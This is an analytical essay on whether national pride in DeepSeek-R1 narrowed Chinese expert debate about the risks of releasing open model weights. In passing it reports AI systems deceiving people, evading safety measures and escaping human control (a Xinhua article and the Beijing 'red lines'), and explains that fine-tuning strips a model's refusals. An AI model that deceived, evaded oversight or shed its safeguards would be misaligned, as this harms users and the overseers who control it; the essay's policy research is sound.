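# Did DeepSeek's success narrow Chinese debate over the risks of open-weight AI?

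## The release of R1 and how a narrowing of debate could be detected

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download, run and change. It performed about as well as leading American systems, which surprised investors and governments, and it became a source of national pride in China. Releasing a powerful model this way also carries risks, and some experts think developers should not do it. The question is whether pride in R1 left Chinese journalists, scholars and policy advisers less room to raise these concerns. Outsiders see only part of what Chinese experts say to one another, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence.

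### Open weights and the case for caution

A language model's weights are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output for a given input. Finding good values for them through training is slow and expensive, but copying them afterwards costs almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run or modify the model. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* that users then work outside the developer's app and API, and keep their data to themselves.

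In English, "open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", since it traditionally also includes the training code and data. Chinese does not make the distinction. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes the Chinese term, 开源, as a loose umbrella term, which the state news agency Xinhua has extended to the architecture of AI chips. A Chinese author who praises 开源 may therefore mean downloadable weights, shared code, or cooperation in general.

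*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) sets out the basic argument for caution. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Someone with the weights can remove these refusals through fine-tuning, a cheap process that trains the model a little further on new examples. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards without the user noticing, so harm does not require bad intent.

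R1 soon provided a mild example. Within weeks of its release, the American company Perplexity put out a version that it said no longer had the original's political censorship, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Many people would welcome that change, but the same access to the weights lets others try to remove the model's refusal to help with a weapon.

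How much this should worry anyone is open to dispute, and an expert can know all the arguments above and still favour open release. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues conceded that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they were concerned about more capable models to come. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that an attacker also needs skill and computing power, and that the most capable open models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

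### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and its founder Liang Wenfeng runs both. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which keeps running costs down. DeepSeek also published smaller models, trained to imitate R1, that need far less hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, came out in December 2024 with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, whereas R1 carried the MIT License, which permits nearly everything.

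Few people had expected a model like R1 from a Chinese company, let alone an obscure one. ChatGPT had surprised China's developers in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips. When the search company Baidu presented its own chatbot in 2023, it showed only pre-recorded sessions. R1 appeared to match OpenAI's o1 model and, by the figures in Caixin Global's *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (2025), cost users between one twenty-fifth and one fiftieth as much. A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any company had before in American stock market history. DeepSeek had developed R1 with little or no direct support from the state.

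### Where Chinese experts argue about AI policy

People outside the leadership help shape China's AI rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a "policy funnel" in which events and Party ideology set the limits, scholars, journalists and companies supply ideas, and ministries write the text. In 2020, for example, a magazine article about how algorithms pushed food-delivery workers into danger caused a public outcry. Within a year, the draft rules on recommendation algorithms included provisions on how such algorithms schedule work.

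The Party uses state media to signal its priorities, and Sheehan treats the frequency of a term in state-run newspapers as a rough measure of the Party's interest in a topic. Academic journals allow more detailed argument. In an early 2025 issue of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, Zheng and Li's *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (2025) weighed the strengths and weaknesses of open and closed source. Think tanks and university institutes publish reports, and large conferences such as the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July, bring together officials, companies and foreign guests. Standards bodies turn general rules into technical requirements. A good deal of the debate also happens in private, through company lobbying and closed meetings with officials.

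Public criticism can change policy. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, proposed rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs. Scholars held roundtables and published objections, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes the episode. But these critics wanted looser rules at a time when the government wanted growth. Someone who argues against releasing model weights is asking for restraint, so the government may be less receptive.

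Censorship hides part of the debate. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that the state has censored articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised a proposed national cyber-identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Wang adds that complaints about job losses and scams do appear in public, especially when people present them as a matter of responsible governance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), platforms such as WeChat and Weibo now use AI to find objectionable posts. This makes it even harder to know what people tried to publish. Self-censorship is a bigger problem for researchers because they have no way to find articles that people chose not to write.

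### The hypothesis

The suspicion that R1 narrowed the debate rests on four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

- R1 became a national achievement.
- People credited open release with a share of that achievement.
- Criticism of open release therefore came to look like criticism of the achievement.
- Experts and journalists who might have warned about open weights did so less, or more quietly.

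There is little doubt that DeepSeek's success stirred national pride. Baptista and Diviggiano, reporting for Reuters, found "pride and glee" among Chinese bloggers, state media and citizens. There is also clear evidence that openness got some of the credit. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, named DeepSeek's open release and low costs as China's contribution to global AI development. A policy brief on a website of China's Ministry of Commerce (2025), *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”*, presented DeepSeek as a new model for open-source AI and urged the government to build on the trend.

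Praise for DeepSeek is weak evidence that discussing its risks became taboo, because people can admire an achievement and still discuss its dangers, and some did. In *人工智能加速普及 风险治理提上日程*, a newspaper article on AI adoption and risk, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, told Yang (2025) that DeepSeek's "thorough" openness had put large and small firms on the same starting line. A few weeks earlier he had warned in public about data breaches and deepfake fraud. Zheng Yongnian, a prominent adviser to Beijing, went further and criticised the celebration itself. He wrote in February 2025 that "excessive nationalism" would harm China in the technology race, according to *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* (The Korea Times, 2025). Yet Zheng also wanted open-source models to become national policy. His example shows that an insider could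 question the mood around DeepSeek, but it doesn't show what would have happened to someone who questioned the release of the weights.

Nobody appears to have published the full argument that R1's success led to silence about open weights, and no known study measures such an effect, so it remains a hypothesis. Catherine Thorbecke comes close in a column for the Taipei Times (2025). She describes exuberance in China's technology sector since DeepSeek's breakthrough, and says that calls for caution had been "largely muted" until then and that sceptics could easily be drowned out. But she is writing about enthusiasm for AI in general. Wang attributes the quiet to political control, which existed long before R1.

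The opposite prediction is also plausible. The Carnegie Endowment study finds that since 2017 Chinese leaders have alternated between loosening control when they think China is behind in technology and tightening it when they feel strong. If that pattern held, R1 should have brought more official attention to risk. The study also suggests that AI companies may now hesitate to depart from the Party's implicit norms, including on safety. They will keep their doubts about open weights to themselves if they think the Party wants openness above all, but may talk about risk more than before if they think it wants security.

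### Four tests

The debate narrowed if warnings became fewer, milder, less public or riskier to voice than they would have been without the celebration of R1. Nobody can observe what people would have said without it, so the practical method is to compare what they said before and after January 2025.

A raw count of warnings can mislead because it ignores the total number of articles. If ten of a hundred articles about open models contained a warning one year and fifteen of a thousand did the next, the number of warnings would rise by half while their share fell from 10 to 1.5 per cent. Readers would come across warnings less often, even if no author had held back. Thorbecke's word "drowned" describes this case, which is different from intimidation.

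The content of warnings matters as much as their number. If the same people moved from strong warnings, such as proposals to withhold the weights of models above some level of capability, to weak ones, such as remarks that open source needs good governance, that would count as narrowing even if the number of warnings stayed the same. The count should exclude commercial arguments for closed models, which Baidu's chief executive made for years before his company released model weights of its own in June 2025. It should also exclude articles about the 安全 of open models that concern political content rather than cyberattacks or pathogens. The word means both "safety" and "security", and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard that lists 31 safety and security risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

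Venue affects who hears experts' warnings. If experts moved from newspapers and open conferences to specialist journals, closed meetings or English-language papers, the public debate would shrink even if their views stayed the same.

Finally, a narrowing of debate could show up as penalties for speakers, such as deleted posts, suspended accounts, attacks in state media or the loss of a position. Lao's case illustrates such penalties, though she was writing about surveillance. The risk of penalties does not seem to have prevented criticism of AI in general in 2025. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) lists many named experts who spoke up in public. The CAC's chief engineer said in April that people were overrating large models, and in June the computer scientist Andrew Yao spoke of "existential risks". These examples make a general chill on talk of AI risk seem unlikely, but none of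 them concerns open weights, so a narrower taboo remains possible.

### Other explanations

Even a clear drop in warnings would not show that R1's success caused it. Chinese experts may have expressed little caution to begin with. Official support for open source goes back at least to the national AI plan of 2017, and if few experts objected to open weights in 2024, a lack of objections in 2025 needs no special explanation. Their statements from 2024 are therefore the baseline for judging any later change.

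Some experts may have changed their minds about the risks of open-weight AI. R1 gave them new evidence about what open release could do for a country cut off from the best chips, and no catastrophe followed its release. Experts who sincerely changed their minds should be able to give reasons and say the same in private as in public.

Companies use free models to attract customers to paid services, and researchers use them to gain credit abroad. DeepSeek's success put pressure on competitors to release their models as well. The models also gained wide use. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of the OpenRouter platform in which the Chinese open models' share of global usage rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later. These incentives explain well why a company would say little about the risks of its own product,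 but they explain much less well why an independent law professor would.

Opinion may also have shifted in favor of open models worldwide. The declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI. The United States did not sign it, but in July the Trump administration also called for leading American open models in its AI Action Plan, and in August OpenAI released one, gpt-oss. If American enthusiasm grew without any patriotic feeling about DeepSeek, Chinese enthusiasm could have too. However, R1 may have contributed to the American shift, which weakens the comparison.

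### Why silence proves little

A hypothetical law professor who publishes a warning about open weights once every two years on average, at irregular intervals, has about a 61 per cent chance of publishing none in a given year, even under no pressure. If the celebration of R1 frightened her into writing half as often, that chance would rise to 78 per cent. The probability of her silence in 2025 is therefore only about 1.3 times as high if she was frightened than if nothing changed, so a reader who was undecided between the two explanations should still be close to undecided.

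If twenty such professors all publish nothing, and their decisions are independent, the ratio grows to about 150 to one, which is strong evidence that something changed. But each would also have a 78 per cent chance of a silent year if they had halved their public output because R1 persuaded them that open release was safe enough, or because a ministry invited them to give their warnings in closed meetings. Counting more silent professors therefore cannot distinguish between fear, persuasion and a move to closed meetings.

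Other evidence could reveal a narrowing of debate, such as a deleted post that somebody saved, an author who explains a change of view, a scholar who says abroad what she no longer says at home, or a leaked instruction to editors. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) mentions that the website China Digital Times published 718 leaked censorship directives to a single video platform, LeTV. They date from 2017 to 2020, years before R1.

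## What Chinese experts said about open models in 2024

Chinese experts publicly warned about advanced AI throughout 2024, and a few spoke of human extinction. Hardly any of these warnings concerned the release of model weights. Most experts who discussed open models that year favoured them, and they gave their reasons months before R1 came out.

### A panel in Beijing

At a panel discussion in Beijing in March 2024, the moderator asked three prominent figures in Chinese AI about the safety of open-source AI. The Intellectual (知识分子), a non-profit organisation that publishes discussions of science on WeChat, hosted the event. Bit Wise (2024), a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who follows Chinese AI policy, translated all of it for the newsletter in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

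Xue Lan heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading research institute. Li Hang runs research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. All three had recently met foreign scientists in Beijing to discuss catastrophic risks from AI, so if general worry about AI led people to worry about open weights, their views should have shown it.

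DeepSeek's success barely narrowed Chinese debate over the risks of open-weight AI. The moderator, biologist Zhou Zhonghe, asked how to deal with the safety risks open source might bring. Zhang replied that open and closed models both carry risks, but "with open-source models, it's easier for us to verify and review". He wanted every AI model to pass a safety certification before release. He also suggested that the field spend 10 or 15 per cent of its research money on safety, because AI "may also lead to human extinction". That made him about as worried as anyone on record in China that year, but he still considered openness an advantage for safety.

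Xue himself raised the main argument against open release, that extremists could misuse the technology, but he thought closing the models would not stop them. "As long as you intend to do evil, you will always find a way," he said, comparing AI to biotechnology, which people can also abuse. He wanted society to build a system to prevent anyone from abusing AI, whether the model was open or closed. He also favoured open source because he thought AI research was still at the stage of basic science, where scientists normally share their results, and companies could compete later on products.

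Li answered in commercial terms, saying that the best company will keep its models closed and the third or fourth may release theirs to gain an advantage. When Zhou asked him to set business aside and consider security, Li talked about business again. His answer resembles the case Baidu's chief executive was making for closed models, and it doesn't count as caution about risk.

Xue and Li did ask for oversight of closed models, but neither proposed special supervision for open ones. Xue said that if a company had business reasons to keep its research closed, regulators would need to supervise it. Li agreed that the government should supervise closed models to some degree. They seem to have reasoned that outsiders can inspect an open model, whereas a closed one needs an official to inspect it, which is close to the opposite of the case for caution about open models.

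Zhang's certification proposal comes closest of anything in the discussion to a limit on open release. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because the release can't be undone, and the test would also need to cover later changes by users, though Zhang made neither point.

The translation is machine-assisted, and Bit Wise corrected only obvious errors. Language Log's blog post *An assessment of AI in China*, which dates the ChinaTalk article to 10 May 2024, describes parts of the article as hard to understand. Individual words in the quotations may therefore be unreliable, but the three speakers' positions are clear enough.

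### Interviews with 19 Chinese experts

People speaking in public may say what the audience or the authorities want to hear, and anonymous interviews are a partial check on this. For *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks* (2024), Xu and Castro interviewed 24 experts between March and June 2024, 19 from China and five from the United Kingdom. The experts worked at universities, research institutes, technology companies and consultancies. Each talked for about an hour in total. Those who did not want to be recorded could instead have several short conversations while the interviewer took notes by hand. Xu and Castro replaced the experts' names with codes such as "3-CN".

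The first question was what worried the experts most about AI safety, and Xu and Castro counted only each expert's initial answer. Seventeen of the 24 named a problem with the systems themselves, such as unreliable behaviour, self-driving car accidents or a failure to build in human values. Four named harm to society, such as deepfake fraud, and three named an irreversible global catastrophe. The published chart combines the two countries, but Xu and Castro associate the existential worries with some of the Chinese experts. At most three of the 19 Chinese experts could have named such a worry first.

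All 24 experts thought open-source AI had significant benefits. They said that outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly and help improve it, developers can work together, and independent programmers get a model trained on far more data than they could collect themselves. These are ordinary technical reasons, and none concerns China's standing in the world or its rivalry with the United States. Praise for open models on those grounds became common after R1.

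When asked about the risks of open-source AI, the Chinese experts consistently put malicious use first, and they also mentioned privacy violations. However, they did not think that closing a model would solve the problem. Expert 3-CN said that for someone with the skill to attack a model, "whether the model is open or closed does not matter". One of the British experts said almost the same thing.

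Xue had used this argument on the panel. It covers determined and skilled attackers, who may succeed either way, but mostly leaves out people who would give up if the task were harder. Suppose that 100 people want a model's help with a crime, and that 20 would get it from a closed model and 35 from an open one. Some criminals would get help in both cases, but open release would add 15 more, an increase that researchers call the marginal risk. Xu and Castro, citing work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, write that this risk is often low. That may well have been right for the models of early 2024, but it could stop being true as models improve.

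Some of the experts complained that no standards guided the use, development and management of open-source AI, and thought this made misuse more likely. Others wanted stricter rules for AI in general. Expert 7-CN said that developers should face consequences if they "ignore safety protocols when releasing AI products", and 4-CN wanted lawmakers to create a way to assess a model's strength at each stage of development, to prevent loss of control. Either rule could restrict an open release, but neither expert singled out open models. Expert 2-CN was pleased that a scholars' draft of an AI law offered money and tax deductions for open-source development.

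Xu and Castro report no interviewee who wanted developers to withhold weights. If one in five Chinese experts had wanted this, a random sample of 19 would have missed them all only about 1 per cent of the time. If one in twenty had, it would have missed them 38 per cent of the time. A random sample of this size could therefore rule out widespread opposition to open weights, but not a small minority. This sample was not random, since Xu and Castro picked people for their expertise and for a range of perspectives. People with strong objections to open source may have been more or less likely to take part, and there is no way to tell which.

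The sponsor and the publisher may also have influenced the findings. The British Embassy in Beijing supported the study, which was meant to explore cooperation between Britain and China. The publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, and the report opens with praise for open source. The report also defines open-source AI to include code and data as well as models, so some interviewees may have been thinking of shared software when they listed the benefits.

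Even so, the interviews are useful because they were private. If Chinese experts had been hiding doubts about open weights in early 2024, at least a few of those doubts should have come out in anonymous conversations with a foreign think tank. Instead, the interviewees said much the same as Xue and Zhang did in public, which suggests that both were sincere. Some interviewees may still have been guarded because a foreign government funded the project.

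### Who warned about AI, and about what

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, keeps the fullest record of what Chinese experts say about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and some specialised systems with dangerous abilities. It published a long survey, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), in May 2024 and a review of the year in early 2025. Because Concordia AI promotes AI safety in China and looks for people who voice concern, either document would probably have included a prominent expert who called for limits on open weights.

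The May survey covers the six months from October 2023 and groups the experts' views under four headings: agreements with foreign scientists, money for safety research, biological risks, and warnings in Party venues. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI, wrote two articles in November and December 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. He warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental work, might lead to the "extinction of humanity". A researcher at the State Council's think tank wrote about language models and biosecurity in January 2024.

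None of the four headings covers open release. Zhou, Ng and Tse excluded the protection of weights against theft from their survey, which partly explains why they don't discuss weights. But they did include the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons, which is the risk usually cited against open release. In discussing policy, they mention open source only as something that scholars' drafts of an AI law would encourage through liability exemptions.

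The agreements with foreign scientists are the most interesting case, because they come close to the subject without touching it. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western experts agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking power
- helping someone to develop weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
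- deceiving people

Xue Lan and Li Hang signed, as did the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. They also backed compulsory registration of models above a certain capability. The third red line, on help with weapons, is hard to reconcile with open weights because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to give such help. A signatory could have concluded that sufficiently capable models should stay closed, but neither of Concordia AI's documents records a Chinese signatory saying so publicly.

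Concordia AI's review of the year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), describes more warnings of the same general kind. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI's potential to wipe out humanity to that of nuclear bombs, and the head of Moonshot AI said a model might develop "its own intentions". At WAIC in July, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao called for provably safe AGI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on the safety of large models in September and three more reports on AI in December. They covered loss of control and the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

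Concordia AI again does not list open release as a separate risk, but it mentions two Chinese studies from 2024 on how to prevent malicious fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models too, but engineers who work on this problem have evidently thought about what happens to a model after it leaves the developer's control. Their work is evidence of technical interest in making open models safer, which is very different from arguing publicly that some models should not be open.

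An essay from December 2024 suggests why security experts might hesitate to make that argument. Its lead author heads an office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay rejects developing AI first and governing it later, and calls for measures against its use for weapons of mass destruction. But it also lists China developing AI more slowly than other countries as a possible threat to national security. To someone who holds both views, a ban on open weights would reduce the danger of misuse but might slow China's AI development, especially if Chinese companies depended on shared models to catch up.

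There is one sign that someone in China thought open release important enough to treat as a separate subject before R1. A survey by Zhou, Ng and Tse lists "Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models", a report co-written by Concordia AI, which advises Chinese policymakers and companies. The word "responsible" suggests conditions for release more than opposition to it.

Concordia AI is not a neutral observer. Companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore have paid it for advice, though it says this work was unconnected with the survey. It also depends on good relations with Chinese institutions and may prefer to stress what Chinese and foreign experts agree on. Its two documents are in English, cover a huge field and give most experts a sentence or two. If an expert discussed open weights in one paragraph of a long Chinese article, summaries this short would probably have left it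 out.

### State media before R1

State media carried some of the year's more alarming statements about AI. In July 2024 Xinhua published an article on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Concordia AI, the article discussed agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. That month the Party's Central Committee also called for an oversight system to ensure the safety of AI. Journalists who wrote about such risks in the second half of 2024 were therefore close to the official line.

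In November the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, gave a full page to three expert essays on overseeing AI. One was about agents. Its author worried about unpredictable results when many agents interact, such as sudden stock market crashes, and about agents that manipulate people's emotions or act in the physical world.

Both publications were about what an AI system might do once deployed. An agent can deceive its user whether its weights are public or kept on a company's server. Openness would matter later, when someone tried to withdraw a dangerous agent. Nothing in Concordia AI's summaries suggests that Xinhua or the People's Daily discussed withdrawing such an agent.

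Two publications, which Concordia AI chose because the outlets carry authority, can't show how often state media warned about anything. But they show at least that before R1, the most official outlets in China could tell their readers that AI might escape human control. Similar articles in 2025 would show that these outlets could still discuss the general subject, but would provide little evidence about open weights, which do not seem to have been part of the earlier discussion.

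### The industry's safety commitments

The companies that make open models gave the clearest public statement that these models need precautions of their own. On 24 December 2024, four weeks before the release of R1, the AI Industry Alliance of China presented six voluntary safety commitments. The alliance works closely with CAICT and has the industry ministry's support. In the first commitment, the signatories promise to set up safety teams, manage risks throughout a model's life and "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" (China AI Industry Alliance 2024, English version).

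The correct number of signatories is 17, which matches both the alliance's list and Concordia AI's count. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, also gives this total when he writes that DeepSeek joined sixteen other companies. He later mentions sixteen new companies because Zhipu had already signed a similar international pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

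DeepSeek is on the list, though the English version translates its Chinese name as "DeepQuest". So are Alibaba and 01.AI, which had released some of the best-known Chinese open models. These companies had strong commercial reasons to keep open source out of the text, but they accepted, at least in principle, that it calls for safety measures.

The text doesn't define "appropriate." A company could claim to have kept its promise by testing how easily strangers can remove a model's safeguards, giving the weights to a few trusted researchers first, or just publishing a page of advice for users. The second commitment is more concrete. It calls for tests before release, including attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave. It covers both open and closed models, and doesn't oblige a company to hold back a model that does badly on the tests.

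Signatories of the Seoul pledge, by contrast, agree to define which levels of risk they consider unacceptable and to decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches them. Singer notes that the Chinese text puts less weight on such thresholds but, unlike the Seoul pledge, has a specific line on open source. He suggests that the government wanted to appear friendly to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that firm limits might have looked too restrictive. The lack of thresholds is a serious omission for open-weight models, because a company has to decide before release what result would make it withhold the model.

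The commitments were voluntary, but CAICT asked the companies to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, with policies from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Singer notes that recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later informed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In July 2025, half a year after R1, CAICT and its partners presented an expanded version at WAIC. According to CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the additions included international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI. The industry therefore expanded its public safety promises while national enthusiasm for DeepSeek was at its height, although the additions were not specifically about open weights.

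### How much caution R1 could have silenced

Some people in China were cautious about the risks of open weights before R1, but this caution was limited and mild. People knew that criminals and extremists could misuse open models, and could say so publicly. A smaller number wanted conditions, such as certification before release, standards for open-source projects or the "appropriate" measures in the companies' pledge. None of the experts in these records publicly proposed that developers withhold the weights of their most capable models. A few may have proposed this in Chinese articles or closed meetings that Concordia AI and ChinaTalk did not cover, but if the position had been common among well-known experts, it should have appeared in a year of panels, interviews and international statements.

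The strongest version of the hypothesis, that R1's success ended an active Chinese campaign against open weights, is hard to believe because there was no such campaign. An expert who praised open source in the spring of 2025 may have been repeating a view they held a year earlier. Xue and Zhang had already explained their support without mentioning DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's success may still have narrowed the debate in a weaker sense. The celebration could have discouraged the few people who wanted conditions on release, or stopped new critics from coming forward as models became more capable. The models of 2024 were weaker than R1, so a reasonable expert could have thought them safe to release while expecting to change her mind later. If the danger grew in 2025 and the warnings did not, the debate could have become narrower than it should have been, even though nobody said less than before.

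Either effect is hard to detect when there are few warnings to count. If, for illustration, Chinese newspapers had printed four warnings about open weights in 2024, chance alone would produce two or fewer in about one year out of four, even if people were just as willing to speak. If they had printed forty, chance would produce twenty or fewer less than once in a thousand years. The real number for 2024 was probably much closer to four, so comparing the number of warnings before and after R1 would reveal little. It is more informative to check whether the people who asked for certification, standards or safety measures in 2024 still asked for them once R1 had become a source of national pride.

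## How Chinese media and leaders received R1

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang. Liang represented the AI industry at the meeting, according to OODA Loop's *China's love of open-source AI may shut down fast*, a summary of a 2025 opinion piece. He was invited before R1 became famous, as Nvidia's shares did not crash until a week after the meeting. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, is a likelier reason for the invitation. The celebration of R1 made official support for open source look like a triumph, but that policy predated both models. China's 2021 five-year plan encouraged developers to publish their code, as Colville, Yang and colleagues point out in *Guided Intelligence*, a study of China's AI strategy.

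### The celebration, January to March 2025

Lunar New Year fell two days after the crash. Crowds travelled to Liang's childhood village in Guangdong province, where banners welcomed him home, according to Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app*. The Korea Times quotes the People's Daily praising China's "unyielding drive for innovation" in the face of American chip controls. Hu Xijin, an outspoken nationalist and former editor of the Global Times, said that the sanctions had "failed to block China's progress". Pan Helin, an expert with the industry ministry, thought R1 showed that China could find its own way without American chips, and Science and Technology Daily boasted that the model didn't need the best Western hardware.

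According to Defense One, Chinese state media did not mention that DeepSeek mainly used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export rules.

Hu and Pan were celebrating a victory over sanctions. A closed model that performed as well on the same chips would have supported their argument equally well. Their remarks show how R1 became a national achievement, but neither gave particular credit to its open release.

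On 17 February Xi Jinping chaired a symposium for the heads of private companies. Liang attended alongside the leaders of China's largest technology firms, and China Media Project interprets the invitation as tacit approval from the Party. By the end of the month, the technology monitoring service Zhiding had counted 72 local governments adapting DeepSeek's model for public services. Officials used it to draft and proofread documents, and some combined it with surveillance cameras to look for missing people, according to The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment attributes part of the rush to provincial officials' desire to attract investment and appear competent. Open weights also made the rush possible, because a city could run the model on its own servers without paying DeepSeek.

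Some journalists began to use the model as an authority. On 21 March, Elephant News asked DeepSeek about the significance of a tax investigation into Sima Nan, a nationalist commentator, and printed the answer word for word without adding any analysis. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* describes this case and a Global Times article about couples who used DeepSeek to settle quarrels. A newsroom that prints a chatbot's output as commentary is unlikely to investigate the chatbot's dangers.

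The government wanted more control over DeepSeek, mainly over what its models told people about politics. The non-profit SpeechMap put 50 politically sensitive questions about China to successive models in Chinese. V3, from December 2024, gave complete answers to 26. The original R1 gave 15, and the version released in late May gave one. China Media Project thinks the government's widespread use of the model probably led to this tightening. The May version's weights were still as free to download as the original's, so officials who worried about the 安全 (safety or security) of DeepSeek's models could act on this without questioning open release.

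### Open source as a national virtue

Pride in DeepSeek alone would not have shielded open release from criticism, but some influential writers gave openness a share of the credit.

Zhou Shuchun, a researcher at China Daily's think tank, used DeepSeek's openness to praise China in an essay of 11 February, *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025). He quoted an unnamed Chinese economist who described DeepSeek's success as "open-source models surpassing closed systems", not as China surpassing the United States. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said almost the same thing to people who thought China was overtaking America. On this view, DeepSeek succeeded because of a method that anyone in any country can use. But Zhou also compared DeepSeek's "open ethos" with China's visa-free entry policies and called the country's rise "unstoppable".

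Other authors described open source in terms of great-power rivalry. In a February column on the news site Guancha, *DeepSeek为什么要开源?* ("Why does DeepSeek want to be open source?"), which the site translated using DeepSeek, Xiong Jie and Sergio Amadeu linked the answer to leadership in AI, which they said American technology giants currently held. In March Qi Dapeng, writing for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, said that DeepSeek had "disrupted US tech hegemony by launching open-source models". Qiu Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong went further in the journal *E-Government* (2025). He compared DeepSeek to the young woman in Apple's "1984" advertisement who hurls a hammer through the screen holding a crowd captive, and he thought its transparent, open-source approach had overturned a Western cultural bias.

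By June, the praise had extended from DeepSeek to open source in general. According to Colville and colleagues, an opinion article in the People's Daily celebrated open source as a counter to the "hegemonic" AI tactics of developed countries. Anyone who accepts this description would see a Chinese expert who wants to keep powerful weights private as recommending those same tactics. That could well make an author hesitate to recommend it, but this is a guess, and no known article from these months attacks a Chinese expert for warning about open weights.

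Patriotic pride in R1's openness is also awkward, because an American can download the model as easily as someone in Hangzhou. The investor Kevin Xu discussed this tension between nationalism and the cosmopolitan ideals of open source in an interview with ChinaTalk.

Ordinary users may not have connected national pride with openness. For Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular users of AI in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Seventeen preferred Chinese products, and their reasons were rarely technical. One said that a local AI was "ours", and a teacher compared using one to "supporting our own team". Yet the products they named included ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, whose models the public could not download at the time. The people in this small sample were proud that the AI was Chinese, whether or not it was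 open. Officials, scholars and commentators did make openness a matter of national pride, and the hypothesis is meant to explain their silence about its risks.

### Baidu changes its mind

Baidu's founder and chief executive, Robin Li, was the best-known opponent of open models in China in 2024. At a developer conference that April, he predicted that open models would fall further behind. He argued that closed models performed better and cost less to run for the same quality of output, and that selling access to them brought in the money a company needs for chips and talented staff. His argument did not include the risk that outsiders could remove an open model's safeguards.

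Li's position changed within four weeks of R1's release. In mid-February 2025 Baidu announced that it would publish the weights of its next generation of models, ERNIE 4.5. A few days later Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much open release helps a good model find users. Baidu published the weights on 30 June. OODA Loop lists Li with the heads of Alibaba and Tencent as a convert to open source.

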